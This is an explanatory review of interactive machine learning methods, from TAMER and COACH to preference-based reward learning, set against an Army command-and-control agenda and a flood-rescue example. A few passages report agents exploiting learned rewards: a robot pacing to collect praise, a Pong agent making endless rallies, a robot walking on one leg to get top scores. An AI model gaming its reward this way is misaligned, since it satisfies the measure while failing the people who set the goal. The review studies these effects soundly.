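# Scalable interactive machine learning: how people guide learning systems, and where the methods fall short in complex decisions

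## What is interactive machine learning, and what would it take to scale it?

Interactive machine learning is a family of methods that let people guide and adapt a learning system's behaviour through instructions, demonstrations or feedback. Someone teaching a robot to load a dishwasher might move its arm by hand, score its attempts, or tell it to start with the plates. Most of these methods were developed on well-defined tasks with one patient person in charge. In *Scalable Interactive Machine Learning for Future Command and Control*, Madison, Novoseller and colleagues (2024) asked what it would take to use them in a military headquarters, a much harder setting. They called the goal scalable interactive machine learning (SIML), meaning interactive learning that keeps working as deadlines, numbers of people and machines, levels of organisation and the scope of the problem vary.

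### Training in a loop

Specialists usually build a machine-learning system by collecting a dataset, choosing how to represent it, fitting a model, testing it and repeating the process. The people who know the subject supply data and answer questions. *Power to the People* (Amershi, Cakmak and colleagues, 2014) describes how this worked for a team that wanted to group proteins by structure. The specialists computed a grouping and took it to a meeting with biochemists, who objected that two proteins did not belong together or that some group was too small. The specialists then adjusted the parameters, recomputed the grouping and called another meeting. The team grew tired of this and wrote algorithms that let people go through many groupings in one sitting.

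Interactive machine learning differs from conventional training in the size and timing of its updates. As Amershi and colleagues describe it, the model changes immediately after a person's input, and each update makes a small change to only the relevant aspect of the model. The person sees the effect at once and can adjust the next input, so even someone who knows nothing about machine learning can steer the model by trial and error. A model that specialists train on a fixed dataset may be excellent, but a user who dislikes its output has to wait for the next round of training.

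Amershi and colleagues credit *Interactive Machine Learning* (Fails and Olsen, 2003) with bringing the term into research on human-computer interaction. Fails and Olsen's program, Crayons, let a designer paint a few strokes on a photograph to mark areas such as skin and background. Crayons trained a classifier on those pixels and showed how it classified the whole image. The designer then painted over any errors to correct them, and a few rounds were enough to produce a skin detector.

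Working this way also changed the engineering. Knox's slides for an MIT course, *Interactive Machine Learning*, reproduce the pages on which Fails and Olsen list the assumptions of classical machine learning: features are few and carefully chosen, training data is limited, and training can take days but not weeks. None of these assumptions held for Crayons. Each pixel had more than 150 features, and the designer could not know which ones mattered. Twenty images could yield over a million labelled pixels, although the total was usually nearer 100,000 because people painted only what needed correcting. The classifier also had to be ready quickly, while the designer waited.

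Definitions of interactive machine learning differ on borderline cases. Knox requires a person to observe the result of learning and then deliberately provide input, as a teacher, that affects further learning. Because the input must be deliberate, this excludes what Zou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Based Human-Agent Collaboration and Interaction Systems*, call implicit feedback, such as preferences that a program infers from clicks and purchases. It also excludes someone who records demonstrations for a machine to learn from later, without seeing the result and responding to it. Madison and colleagues include that case, and their broader definition seems better for planning under pressure, because a commander's standing orders and later corrections are both attempts to steer the same system. Baraka, Idrees and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Interactive Robot Learning*, take a view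 closer to Knox's. They worry that robotics is drifting towards an arrangement in which people only provide demonstrations and robots learn alone from huge stores of recorded data.

### Twelve boats and five districts

Suppose a river has flooded and a coordinator has 12 rescue boats to share among five districts. Every hour, a program proposes where each boat should go next. Reports from the districts arrive late, and priorities change during the day. The program is an agent, which in this field means a learning system that chooses actions. The coordinator is its trainer, a person who guides the agent in any form.

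The usual mathematics for such an agent comes from reinforcement learning, that is, learning by trial and error so as to collect as much reward as possible. At each step the agent receives an observation of the current state s (water levels, boat positions, calls for help) and picks an action a (an assignment of boats). A reward function r(s, a) returns a number for that action in that state. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each situation, and learning means adjusting the policy so as to raise the expected value of

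r(s₀, a₀) + γ·r(s₁, a₁) + γ²·r(s₂, a₂) + …

Here γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.9, a rescue six hours from now counts a little over half as much as a rescue now. Nobody would let an agent learn this by trial and error on real people, so the trials would have to happen in a simulator.

All of this requires a reward function, which somebody has to write. If the agent gets one point for each person it brings to dry land, it may well learn to run short trips to the nearest crowded district while nine people sit on a distant farm roof until dark. Adding a bonus for distance can lead to other odd behaviour. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) observe in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* that in many real problems, defining a valid reward function is as hard as solving the problem, and that a true one may not exist where the judgement is subjective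 and inconsistent. A common remedy is to fit a reward model, a learned function that predicts how highly a person would rate a behaviour, and then use its predictions to train the policy. Other methods skip the reward model and adjust the policy directly from what the trainer does.

The example is a small disaster, but it has the features that make the Army group's setting hard. It is complex, in that many quantities affect one another. If the boats are interchangeable, there are only 1,820 ways to divide them among the districts, and a computer can list them all. But a boat sent east at noon won't be in the west at one o'clock, so the choice is among sequences of allocations, and there are roughly 10⁷⁸ of those over 24 hours.

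The problem also changes over time. At two o'clock the hospital's generator fails and its patients become the top priority, so an assignment that the coordinator praised at one o'clock is now bad. Reports can also arrive late. A message that the eastern district is under water might describe conditions five minutes ago or ninety minutes ago, and the right response depends on which.

It is also ill-defined. The coordinator cannot say how many people on roofs should wait for one dialysis patient, and may never have considered the question before a proposal depended on it. By evening the coordinator can count the people rescued, but cannot know how many a different assignment would have saved.

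### What a trainer can give the agent

Baraka and colleagues sort the signals people give robots into demonstrations, corrections, evaluations and rankings. They treat natural language separately because one sentence can serve as several of these at once. The flood coordinator could use the same kinds of signals.

| Form of guidance | What the trainer has to do | What the agent gets | In the flood |
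|---|---|---|---|
| Score (evaluative feedback) | Watch what the agent has just done and rate it | A number for that behaviour, with no hint of what would have been better | "The ten o'clock assignment: 4 out of 10" |
| Preference comparison | Look at two behaviours and pick the better one | An order between the two, but not how good either is | "Plan A over plan B" |
| Demonstration | Do the task competently | Examples of which action to take in which situation | The coordinator assigns all 12 boats for a morning |
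| Correction | Spot an error and supply something better | An improvement on a behaviour the agent already has | "Move two of the northern boats east" |
| Instruction | Put a goal, rule or reason into words | A statement that may cover many situations, once the agent can connect the words to things it can observe and do | "Always keep one boat near the hospital" |

Besides correcting the agent, a trainer can temporarily take over and act in its place, which researchers call an intervention.

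*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) defines these differences formally. A segment of behaviour, ξ, is a run of states and actions. A rating assigns ξ a whole number from 1 to 10. A comparison takes two segments and returns "better", "worse" or "equal". A demonstration is a segment from an expert's policy and does not refer to anything the agent did. A correction starts from the agent's own segment and returns a change Δξ such that ξ + Δξ is better than ξ. The paper also defines descriptions, which attach a value to a set of features (any trip upstream after dark is bad, for example) and so apply beyond any one segment.

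Feedback that takes little effort to give tends to be vague. Scores are easy to give, but Baraka and colleagues point out that they vary between people and with how closely each person is paying attention. Comparisons are useful when nobody can name the ideal, but much less so when both options are poor. In their example, someone wearing an exoskeleton can hardly rank two uncomfortable gaits. Demonstrations provide far more information, provided that the trainer can do the task at all. A coordinator can probably place 12 boats by hand, but probably not 200. Zou and colleagues distinguish guidance given before, during and after a task. A midnight verdict on the day's assignments comes after the task, so it can only help with the next flood.

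Experiments have not found one best form of feedback. One of the most direct comparisons, by Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, tested six kinds in ten simulated environments: six walking, running or swimming bodies, a robot arm and three driving tasks. They used no human trainers. Software generated 10,000 items of each kind from agents that had already mastered the tasks, and new agents then learned from reward models fitted to those items. Descriptions and comparisons between descriptions generally did best, but demonstrations did best for the swimming body. In three environments, some kinds of feedback brought the new agent level with the expert. In others, including the swimmer, every kind fell well short of training on the true reward. The result for descriptions is weak evidence about human feedback, because each description was an average of the true reward over a cluster of similar situations,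 and no coordinator could write 10,000 of those. The finding that the best kind of feedback changed with the task is more believable.

Studies suggest that people do not want to teach in only one way. Amershi and colleagues report an experiment in which users taught a simulated drone and could choose at any moment between demonstrating, giving feedback and supplying an example of a concept. Nobody taught by feedback alone, and most turned to it after trying something else. In another experiment, a robot chose its own questions, which in theory is efficient because the learner gains more from each answer. The participants found the constant questioning annoying, and some reported that it made them "turn their brain off". An agent that needs fewer answers can still demand too much attention from the person giving them, especially someone with other work to do, such as a flood coordinator.

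### The Army's agenda

Madison and colleagues wrote their paper for a military audience and presented it at a NATO symposium in Koblenz in April 2024. Nine of the group's ten members work at the U.S. Army Research Laboratory, which sponsored the research, and the tenth works at the Army's Mission Command Battle Lab. The paper sets out a research agenda and contains no experiment. It covers command and control, the military process of deciding, ordering, monitoring and adjusting action, which the group considers too slow and too linear for the wars it expects.

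McDowell, Novoseller and colleagues (2024) describe the purpose of the research in a companion paper, *Re-Envisioning Command and Control*. They imagine a suite of programs that drafts, analyses and compares courses of action (the Army's term for candidate plans put before a decision-maker) and keeps revising them as data come in. They hope this would speed up planning, because steps that staffs now take in sequence would happen at the same time. They also hope that units that lose radio contact could predict one another's moves, and that a headquarters would keep what it has learned when its people rotate out.

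The companion paper makes its case partly through a fictional scenario in which Staff Sergeant Hill adjusts plans by talking to the system, sketching on a board, moving pieces in a virtual sandbox, or highlighting part of a plan and saying "good", "bad" or "fix that". Elsewhere in the paper, staff state objectives, forbid an approach near a mountain, and teach the system which features they prefer by choosing among plans. Together, these examples cover almost every row of the table above, with all the input going to one system during an operation. McDowell and colleagues place most of this interaction in the far future.

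To get there, the agenda proposes research in three areas. The first is planning algorithms that accept many forms of guidance from many people at several levels of command, even when communications fail. The second is teams of people and machines: who should do what, which people work well with such systems, how to train them, and how to reach calibrated trust, which means relying on a system as much as its reliability warrants. The third is flexible scaling, which the group suspects will be the hardest to carry out.

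Earlier work in this field used "scale" more narrowly. *Interactive Machine Learning at Scale With CHISSL* (Arendt, Grace and Volkova, 2018) describes a tool that sorts large collections of items as a user drags and drops examples. "Scale" there refers to the quantity of data, and the work of each update grows in proportion to the number of items. Madison and colleagues use the term for four other quantities.

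The first item on their list is the time available for a decision, which may range from minutes to days. An Army rule of thumb tells commanders to use one third of it for their own planning and leave two thirds to subordinates, which would give the flood coordinator 20 minutes of each hour. The group suggests that a system should adapt to the time available by varying how many alternatives it presents, how many simulations it runs and what kind of guidance it requests. In 20 minutes, the coordinator might comment on six assignments. If a levee breaks and there are only three minutes, it would be more useful for the system to present two assignments and ask for a simple choice.

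Scaling in numbers applies to both people and agents. The group wants systems that can plan for hundreds of units or more, but it is just as concerned with what happens when only two people are left to guide the system and they lack some of the others' expertise. For example, neighbouring towns may send the coordinator 70 more boats, or the only person on duty at three in the morning may not be the one who knows the hospital. A method that works for a large fleet but requires five supervisors has not scaled in this sense if it fails when four of them go home.

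Hierarchy covers the levels at which people give guidance, from a boat crew to a district chief to a regional headquarters. It also covers the possibility that someone adds or removes a level partway through. The group calls its fourth dimension the "problem sphere", the part of the world that the system has to model closely. This may be a reservoir upstream when the system is planning for tomorrow, or two streets when it is planning for the next hour.

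A more radical way to scale is to need fewer people. Liu et al. (2026), in *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, describe a "scalability paradox" in which the people who keep a robot safe while it learns also limit how long and how widely it can train, because they tire, react late and cost money. Their method needs no supervisor during training. This is attractive when the goal is fixed and a machine can check whether the robot has reached it. But the flood coordinator sets the priorities, and an agent left alone would keep pursuing this morning's priorities even if they had since changed.

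McDowell and colleagues reject full replacement of the staff, and a follow-up by largely the same group, *"New" Challenges for Future C2* (Madison, McDowell and colleagues, 2025), gives a further reason for keeping people involved. It draws on meaningful human control, an idea from the debate over autonomous weapons. On that view, it is unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control, and a person who presses a button on a computer's cue without understanding the situation does not supply such control. This makes scaling harder, because a system that handled 200 boats by reducing the coordinator's job to giving approvals would lack meaningful human control even though it met the target for numbers.

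The 2024 agenda expects smaller applications to appear more widely within five years and advanced systems by 2040. It cites the Army's testing and security requirements but offers no model or data to support these dates. It also says that applications of the research on teams may begin to emerge "as early as 2040", which would make that year the earliest they would appear rather than a deadline. In July 2026, nearly halfway through the five years, the Army Research Laboratory still described its own planning program, COA-GPT, as experimental in *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026).

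## How does an agent learn from a person's running scores?

Anyone who can tell good behaviour from bad can score an agent while it works, even if they could not do the task themselves. To learn from these scores, the agent needs one rule for interpreting a score and another for deciding which of its actions the score applies to. Researchers have tried several versions of both rules.

### Predicting the score

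Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, introduced the method that most later work builds on. They called it TAMER, for Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement. TAMER assumes that the trainer has some function H(s, a) in mind that gives a score to action a in state s. The agent cannot see H, so it fits a reward model, Ĥ, to estimate it. It ignores any reward that the task itself might supply. At every time step the program runs through the same cycle:

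1. It collects the trainer's score, h, since the last step.
2. If h is not zero, it subtracts the score that Ĥ predicted and adjusts Ĥ to shrink the error.
3. It observes the new state and computes Ĥ for each available action.
4. It takes the action with the highest predicted score.

A zero leaves the model unchanged, because a silent trainer may be satisfied, distracted or out of the room.

Suppose the flood coordinator's program predicts a score of 3 for sending a spare boat west and 2 for sending it east. It sends the boat west, and the coordinator scores that −1. The error is −4, so a model that corrects half of each error lowers its prediction for west to 1. The next time the same situation arises, the program sends the boat east. It has tried something new without experimenting at random, and Knox and Stone found this kind of exploration sufficient in their tasks. They note that it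 would not be if the trainer did not know about some actions or could not judge them.

Nine trainers taught TAMER agents to play Tetris by pressing one key for good and another for bad. By the third game, the agents were clearing about 66 lines per game. A program that learned without a trainer needed 120 games to reach 50 lines. Other programs eventually cleared hundreds of thousands of lines, but they learned nothing in their first 500 games. Most of the trainers had stopped scoring by the end of the fifth game because they did not think they could improve the agent further. TAMER therefore learned quickly but levelled off far below the best programs, which may be a good tradeoff when trials take a lot of time or money.

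### Why the agent looks only one step ahead

TAMER sets the discount factor γ to 0, so the agent considers only the next score. In *Supplemental site for Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, Knox and Stone give this as the first step in converting a standard program to TAMER.

The argument for this short-sightedness is that the trainer has already looked ahead. A trainer may mark down a Tetris placement because it leaves a hole that will cause trouble ten pieces later. The score then covers the long-term effects, so the agent doesn't need to add up future scores. But the agent then relies entirely on the trainer's foresight. If the coordinator praises sending a boat east at noon, forgetting that the west will need it at one o'clock, the agent cannot detect the mistake.

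An agent that looks further ahead can perform worse, because people give more praise than blame. Suppose a trainer gives a robot +2 for every step towards a door and −1 for every step away from it. Walking five steps to the door earns 10 points and ends the exercise, while pacing back and forth for 100 steps earns 50. An agent that maximises the total will therefore pace, whereas one that considers only the next score will walk to the door. Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, call this the problem of "positive circuits" and present experiments that support their account. They point out that earlier systems had also given unusually little weight to future human scores, apparently without anyone noticing the pattern.

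The same article reports the first agent to learn successfully from human scores while looking far ahead. It worked when the task continued after the agent reached the goal, so that reaching the goal no longer ended the praise. But this agent updated its estimate for every state in full sweeps, which is feasible only for small problems. When Knox and Stone concentrated the updates on states near the agent, as they expected larger problems to require, the bias towards praise caused trouble again.

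### Which decision earned the score?

People take time to react, and a fast agent may have made several more decisions by the time a score arrives. TAMER divides the credit for a score among recent decisions, giving each one a share equal to the probability that the trainer was scoring that decision.

Suppose each decision lasts 0.2 seconds, and the designer assumes that a score concerns something that happened between 0.2 and 0.8 seconds earlier, with every moment in that window equally likely. The most recent decision gets no credit, because nobody reacts that quickly. The three before it each get a third of the credit, and older ones get none. If Ĥ had predicted 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 for those three decisions, its combined prediction would be their average, 0.5, so a score of 0.5 would produce no error and the agent would learn nothing from it.

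Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017) changed this calculation in *Deep TAMER*. Their method compares the score with the prediction for each decision separately, so in the same example it would raise the prediction of 0.2 and lower the one of 0.8. They suspected this was closer to what trainers mean, since a score usually concerns one particular action.

Their main aim was to make TAMER work from images. The original uses a linear model over features that a programmer has chosen, which does not work when the input is a screen of pixels. Three of the four researchers worked at the U.S. Army Research Laboratory, where the agenda for SIML later took shape. They tested their method on the Atari game Bowling, in which two successive frames contain 51,200 numbers. Before any human training, they used only images from random play to train one neural network to compress the frames to 100 numbers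 and a second to redraw the frames from those numbers. A much smaller network then learned to predict the trainer's score for each of the four possible actions from the 100 numbers. To get more out of each score, the program stored it with the decisions it might apply to and trained on it repeatedly.

Nine people each trained an agent for 15 minutes, giving roughly 1,000 scores. On average, the agents played better than their trainers after 7 minutes and better than a professional game tester after 15. The original TAMER learned nothing useful from the same images, and neither did two standard reinforcement-learning programs in the same time. Each trainer had played only two games when the experimenters measured their skill, which makes the comparison with people less impressive. Still, the result shows that a person can train an agent to play a game better than they do. Warnell and colleagues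 tested only this game.

The timing assumption mattered here because trainers tended to wait until the pins fell, 2 to 4 seconds after the throw. A window from 0.2 to 4 seconds worked better than a curve from the TAMER work that placed most of the credit within the last second. The designer therefore has to know how long the trainer waits to see a result. In the flood, that wait could be an hour for one boat and most of the day for another. In 2009, Knox and Stone had already listed hidden behaviour and delayed results as problems for future work.

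### Scores that depend on what the agent already does

TAMER treats a score as a fixed label, so the same action in the same situation should always get the same score. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) argue in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* that people instead judge an action against the agent's current behaviour, praising a mediocre action from a poor performer and punishing the same action from a good one.

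To test this, MacGlashan and colleagues asked people online to train a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without walking on green squares. They rated each of the dog's steps on a slider from −50 to 50. The researchers had scripted the dog to behave badly, acceptably or well in the first two rounds. In the third round, every dog took the same acceptable but indirect route. People rated its first step +9.8 on average if they had previously seen a bad dog, −18.3 if they had seen an acceptable one and −10.8 if they had seen a good one.

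Their algorithm, Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans (COACH), treats a score as an estimate of the advantage function:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Q(s, a) is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action a now and then follows its current policy. V(s) is the total it can expect if it follows that policy from the start. The advantage is how much the action improves on the policy. Suppose three actions are worth 2, 5 and 8. If the agent always takes the worst one, the middle action has an advantage of +3. Once the agent has learned to take the best one, the same middle action has an advantage of −3. A TAMER agent would fit a single number to both scores, somewhere between them.

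COACH has no model of the trainer's scores to confuse in this way. It uses each score, f, to push the policy directly:

Δθ = α · f · ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

Here θ is the set of adjustable numbers in the policy, π(s, a) is the probability that the policy chooses action a in state s, and α sets the size of each update. The gradient ∇π is the direction of change in θ that makes the action more likely. Praise moves the policy in that direction, blame moves it the opposite way, and silence leaves it unchanged. Dividing by π(s, a) keeps common actions from gaining probability just because they are chosen more often. If the scores equal the advantage on average, the policy converges to a local optimum, which no small change would improve.

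The dog experiment is good evidence that people's scores depend on the agent's current behaviour, but weaker evidence that the scores follow the advantage function in particular. An action that the agent already takes every time has an advantage of zero, yet people who had watched the acceptable dog punished it when it kept behaving the same way. They may have been comparing its behaviour with what they wanted as well as with what it had done before.

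MacGlashan and colleagues also tried COACH on a small wheeled robot that made a decision every 33 milliseconds. It learned five behaviours, such as following a ball, in under two minutes each. For most scores, the program used a record of past decisions that faded by half in under half a second. For a special +4 button, it used a record that took nearly four minutes to fade by half, so the trainer could reward a whole sequence at once. TAMER learned only the three simpler behaviours and tended to forget them.

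One case shows why. The group first used many rapid rewards to teach the robot to stay still near the ball, then taught it to drive forward when it saw only a cylinder. When both objects were present, it correctly stayed still. The group rewarded it once for this, and it then drove forward. If the rapid rewards had added up to a predicted score of 10 for staying, a single reward worth 1 would fall short of that prediction and pull it down. Under COACH, any reward for staying makes staying more likely. But the group designed this case to expose the fault, and the robot's only trainer was one of the researchers, who knew which training strategies COACH could exploit.

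Later work carried COACH over to images as well. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) applied a version of it to raw pixels in the game Minecraft. (An unrelated method with the same acronym learns from corrective advice, as *Learning Gaussian Policies from Corrective Human Feedback* (2019) explains.)

### Fifty trainers and three games

Most of these experiments had a handful of trainers, and some used the designers themselves. In *GUIDE*, Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2024) recruited 50 adults who knew nothing about the algorithms or the tasks, and paid them $20 each. Their method, also called GUIDE, replaced the keys with an on-screen window over which the trainer moved a mouse. The pointer's position gave a continuous score for every decision, which allowed finer distinctions than a choice of good, neutral or bad. The program shifted all the scores back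 by a fixed delay, 2 seconds in one game and 1 second in the other two, instead of spreading each score over a range of earlier decisions. The researchers chose those delays after trying the games themselves.

GUIDE adds the human score to the task reward and trains on the sum with DDPG, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. With γ at 0.99, the agent looks far ahead, which seems to risk the positive circuits that Knox and Stone warned about. The maze games probably avoid them because each step subtracts one point and a trainer's score cannot exceed one, so wandering never produces a net gain. In other tasks, somebody would have to choose how heavily to weigh the human score. *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2025), which decoded approval from brain signals, compared weights of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7. A weight of 0.7 worked best, though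 the best value may depend on the task and the decoder's accuracy.

While the person was scoring, a second network learned to predict the scores. After 10 minutes of human guidance, this network replaced the person for another 10 minutes. Ji and Chen (2025), who reused the recordings in *Pref-GUIDE*, report 5 minutes of guidance for the bowling game. To support the use of the second network, Zhang and colleagues give examples of its predictions on new runs. They do not compare it with training that continued on the task reward alone, so it is hard to tell how much the second network contributed.

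The results varied by game. In a modified version of Bowling, all the methods performed about equally, with GUIDE slightly ahead of DDPG alone. In Find Treasure, the agent had to search a maze it could see only in part. In Hide-and-Seek, it had to catch a moving opponent that followed simple rules. Zhang and colleagues discuss these two games together and report that GUIDE's success rate was up to 30 percent higher than that of DDPG alone and up to 50 percent higher than that of a version of Deep TAMER they had adapted for continuous actions. GUIDE also reached the level of the unguided baseline in half the training time. It is unclear whether the 30 percent describes all 50 trainers or only the 15 who scored best on a set of cognitive tests. For the whole group, Zhang and colleagues claim "a large margin" over the baseline but give no number.

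Zhang and colleagues also trained agents in the two mazes on a dense reward, a formula that gives feedback at every step. The formula rewarded exploration until the target came into view, then rewarded getting closer to it. They regarded this as an upper limit for GUIDE because it had no human noise or delay. The agents of the top 15 trainers came closer to this limit than the average agent did, but still fell short. So it seems better to use such a formula where an expert can write one, as in these mazes, and the case for human scores rests on tasks where nobody can.

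Before the training, participants took cognitive tests of six skills, including reflexes, mental rotation of shapes and recognising a maze from a video. People who ranked higher tended to produce better agents, and the strongest predictors were mental rotation and fitting shapes together. Quick reflexes were associated with success in Hide-and-Seek, which makes sense if slow scores are attached to the wrong moment. Zhang and colleagues report that the overall link is statistically significant (p = 0.001), but the correlation coefficient they print is larger than 1, which is impossible, so the strength of the link is unknown. The link also doesn't prove that spatial skill makes someone a better trainer, because people who concentrate harder might do well on both the tests and the training.

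The first TAMER paper also found differences between trainers. Nineteen people trained a simulated car to rock its way out of a valley. Agents taught by the five best trainers beat every version of the standard algorithm, while those taught by the five worst did somewhat worse than a well-tuned version. Programming experience did not explain the difference, since the four trainers without a computer science background did at least as well as the other fifteen. An organisation might therefore select or train its trainers.

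### What the games leave out

These methods need more scores than people could easily give in slower work. Ji and Chen report a rate of about two values a second, at which a GUIDE participant supplied some 1,200 scores in 10 minutes. A coordinator who scored one set of boat assignments every hour would need seven weeks to give as many. A simulator could run faster, but the coordinator would still have to understand each simulated hour well enough to judge it.

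In the mazes, a trainer could also see within seconds whether the agent was doing well, since an episode lasted at most 15 seconds. The goal never changed, so the experiments do not show how well a stand-in works after the trainer's priorities change. Each person guided only one agent and had no other task. Zhang and colleagues describe their tasks as moderately complex and leave larger deployments to future work.

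No other laboratory appears to have published a replication of GUIDE. Ji and Chen belong to the group that developed GUIDE and reused its data, so their results are not an independent check. Simulated trainers are a poor substitute for people, though they would make replication easier. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), eight people often gave different ratings to runs with similar rewards, but simulated raters did not.

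Studies of physical robots have mostly been small. Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues (2026), in *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found 20 studies from 2020 to 2025 that used real participants and measured effects on both the person and the robot. Half were pilots with fewer than 25 people, and the participants in the few larger studies did not represent the intended users. The group also ran a virtual reality experiment in which a robot moved around near people. Feedback that participants volunteered reflected how safe they felt better than feedback the system requested. This is a reason to doubt that more frequent scores are always better, although the experiment did not test a continuous score like GUIDE's.

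The GUIDE recordings raise a similar doubt. When Ji and Chen grouped similar stretches of behaviour by the same agent, they found that a single trainer had often given very different scores within a group. They suspect that people reward effort early on and later expect results, much as Knox and Stone guessed in 2009. They therefore used the scores only to rank moments within five seconds of each other, not as absolute values.

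## How does an agent learn from comparisons between behaviours?

Someone who cannot decide whether a plan deserves 6 or 7 out of 10 may still see at once that it is better than another plan. In preference-based learning, the trainer only makes comparisons like this, and the system fits a reward model to many of them to estimate what the trainer values.

### From a choice to a reward

Most of these methods rely on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that every option has a hidden value and that people usually, but not always, pick the option with the higher one. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, applied it to short stretches of behaviour. Their reward model gives a number to every step, and the value of a stretch is the sum over its steps. If the two sums are R₁ and R₂, the predicted chance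 that the person prefers the first stretch is

P(1 ≻ 2) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

Suppose the flood coordinator is comparing two plans for the next six hours. The reward model's hourly predictions add up to 2 for plan A and 1 for plan B. Since exp(2) is about 7.39 and exp(1) is about 2.72, the predicted chance that the coordinator prefers A is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or about 73 percent. Similarly, the gap between two chess players' ratings predicts how often the stronger one wins.

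The coordinator's answer then shows how good the prediction was. Researchers call each answer a label, and they measure the error with the cross-entropy loss, which they add up over all the labels:

loss = −[μ₁ · log P(1 ≻ 2) + μ₂ · log P(2 ≻ 1)]

Here μ₁ is 1 if the person chose the first option and 0 if they chose the second, and μ₂ is the reverse. For a tie, both are one half. The loss is −log 0.73, or about 0.31, if the coordinator picks A, and about 1.31 if the coordinator picks B. Training adjusts the reward model to reduce the total loss. Each answer pushes on the gap between the two plans' predicted rewards with a strength equal to the prediction error, which is 0.27 for the expected answer and 0.73 for the surprising one.

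People also sometimes click the wrong button. Under the formula alone, one careless answer about two plans whose values differ by 8 adds about 8 to the loss, enough to distort the model. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that 10 percent of answers are random. The predicted chance of any answer then never falls below 5 percent, so a single mistake never adds more than about 3 to the loss.

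The agent uses ordinary reinforcement learning to improve its policy against the current reward model. As the agent acts, the program picks pairs of clips from its behaviour to show to a person, and keeps refitting the reward model to all the answers so far. Because the reward model can rate behaviour that nobody has watched, the agent can practise for hundreds of hours using one hour of answers. COACH, by contrast, learns only while someone is giving feedback.

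The learned reward is still ambiguous, because adding 5 to it for every hour leaves all the predictions unchanged, as long as the plans are equally long. But an agent that could prolong the exercise would then do so, like the robot that paced back and forth to collect praise. Christiano and colleagues shifted the learned rewards to average zero and removed early endings from their tasks. Another reason for removing early endings was that the agent can learn that falling is bad if an episode stops when a robot falls over. The change also kept the agent from gaining anything by prolonging an episode.

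### From 900 labels to 50

Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind tried the method on eight simulated robotics tasks and seven Atari games. They hid the true reward from the agent and used it only to measure the results. Contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of the task, then compared pairs of clips, each a second or two long. Each comparison took them 3 to 5 seconds.

With about 700 labels, the agent nearly matched programs trained on the true reward in all eight robotics tasks. The evidence from human labels is limited, since each task had only one run with them, and one of the researchers labelled two of the tasks. Atari took 5,500 labels per game, and the results were mixed. In Q*bert, the agent never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are hard to follow. In the racing game Enduro, it beat a program trained on the real score, because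 people favoured any progress towards overtaking another car, and the other program seldom overtook one by chance.

The method is most useful when a task has no score. With 900 labels and less than an hour of work, the researchers taught a one-legged robot to do backflips, a behaviour whose reward function would be hard to write.

People had to keep comparing behaviours throughout training. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the labels at the start, the reward model captured only part of what mattered, and the agent learned to maximise that incomplete reward. In Pong it sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, which led to endless rallies. Early labels compare clumsy behaviours, so they give little information about the quite different behaviour of a practised agent.

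*PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) reduced the number of labels with two changes. First, the agent explores alone before a person compares any clips, with a reward for reaching states unlike those it has already visited. An untrained agent moves so incoherently that a person can hardly choose between two clips, but after this exploration the first clips show a variety of coherent movements. Second, PEBBLE lets the agent reuse its past experience. This can make learning much faster, but the stored rewards go out of date whenever the reward model changes. The 2017 method avoided this problem by learning only from fresh experience, whereas PEBBLE recalculates the reward of every stored step after each update to the reward model and continues to use all of them.

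In three walking and running tasks, PEBBLE with 1,400 labels performed as well as a program that trained on the true reward. A version of the older method fell short of its own benchmark even with more labels. Lee and colleagues also tested PEBBLE with 700 and 400 labels. Software produced all these labels from the true reward, so they contained no mistakes.

The researchers were the only human trainers. They used 200 labels to teach a four-legged robot to wave a leg and 50 to teach a one-legged robot to do a backflip. The 2017 group had used 900 for the backflip, but the comparison is rough because neither group had a numerical measure of a good backflip. The researchers also found that a walking robot could get top scores from its hand-written reward while using only one leg, and they used 200 labels to train one that walked on both.

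Christiano and colleagues found that people gave comparisons more consistently than scores. When they tested which worked better, software supplied both kinds of answer, so the test does not show whether people's comparisons work better than people's scores. Comparisons worked much better in the robotics tasks, probably because the rewards there varied so much in scale that exact totals were hard to fit. In Atari, neither was consistently better.

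### Which pairs are worth asking about?

Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 labels cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, not much more than the $25 of computing for the same experiment. They therefore saw little left to gain from using fewer labels. A coordinator in the middle of a flood has little time to answer questions, so the program should avoid those whose answers it can already predict.

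Christiano and colleagues trained three reward models on different samples of the labels, drew ten times as many candidate pairs as they needed, and showed people the pairs on which the three disagreed most. Lee and colleagues usually chose pairs in which each option's predicted chance of being preferred was closest to 50 percent. The two rules can select different pairs. If three models give plan A a 90, 50 and 10 percent chance of being preferred, the coordinator's answer will help show which of them is right. If all three give it 50 percent, the plans may be equally good, and the answer may improve the models very little.

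Neither rule is dependable. Choosing by disagreement made the agent worse in some of the 2017 tasks. In the PEBBLE experiments, both rules beat random choice for the four-legged robot but not for two simpler bodies. Ideally, the program would choose the question that most improves the agent's eventual behaviour, but nobody can compute that improvement exactly, because it depends on everything the agent might do after each possible answer.

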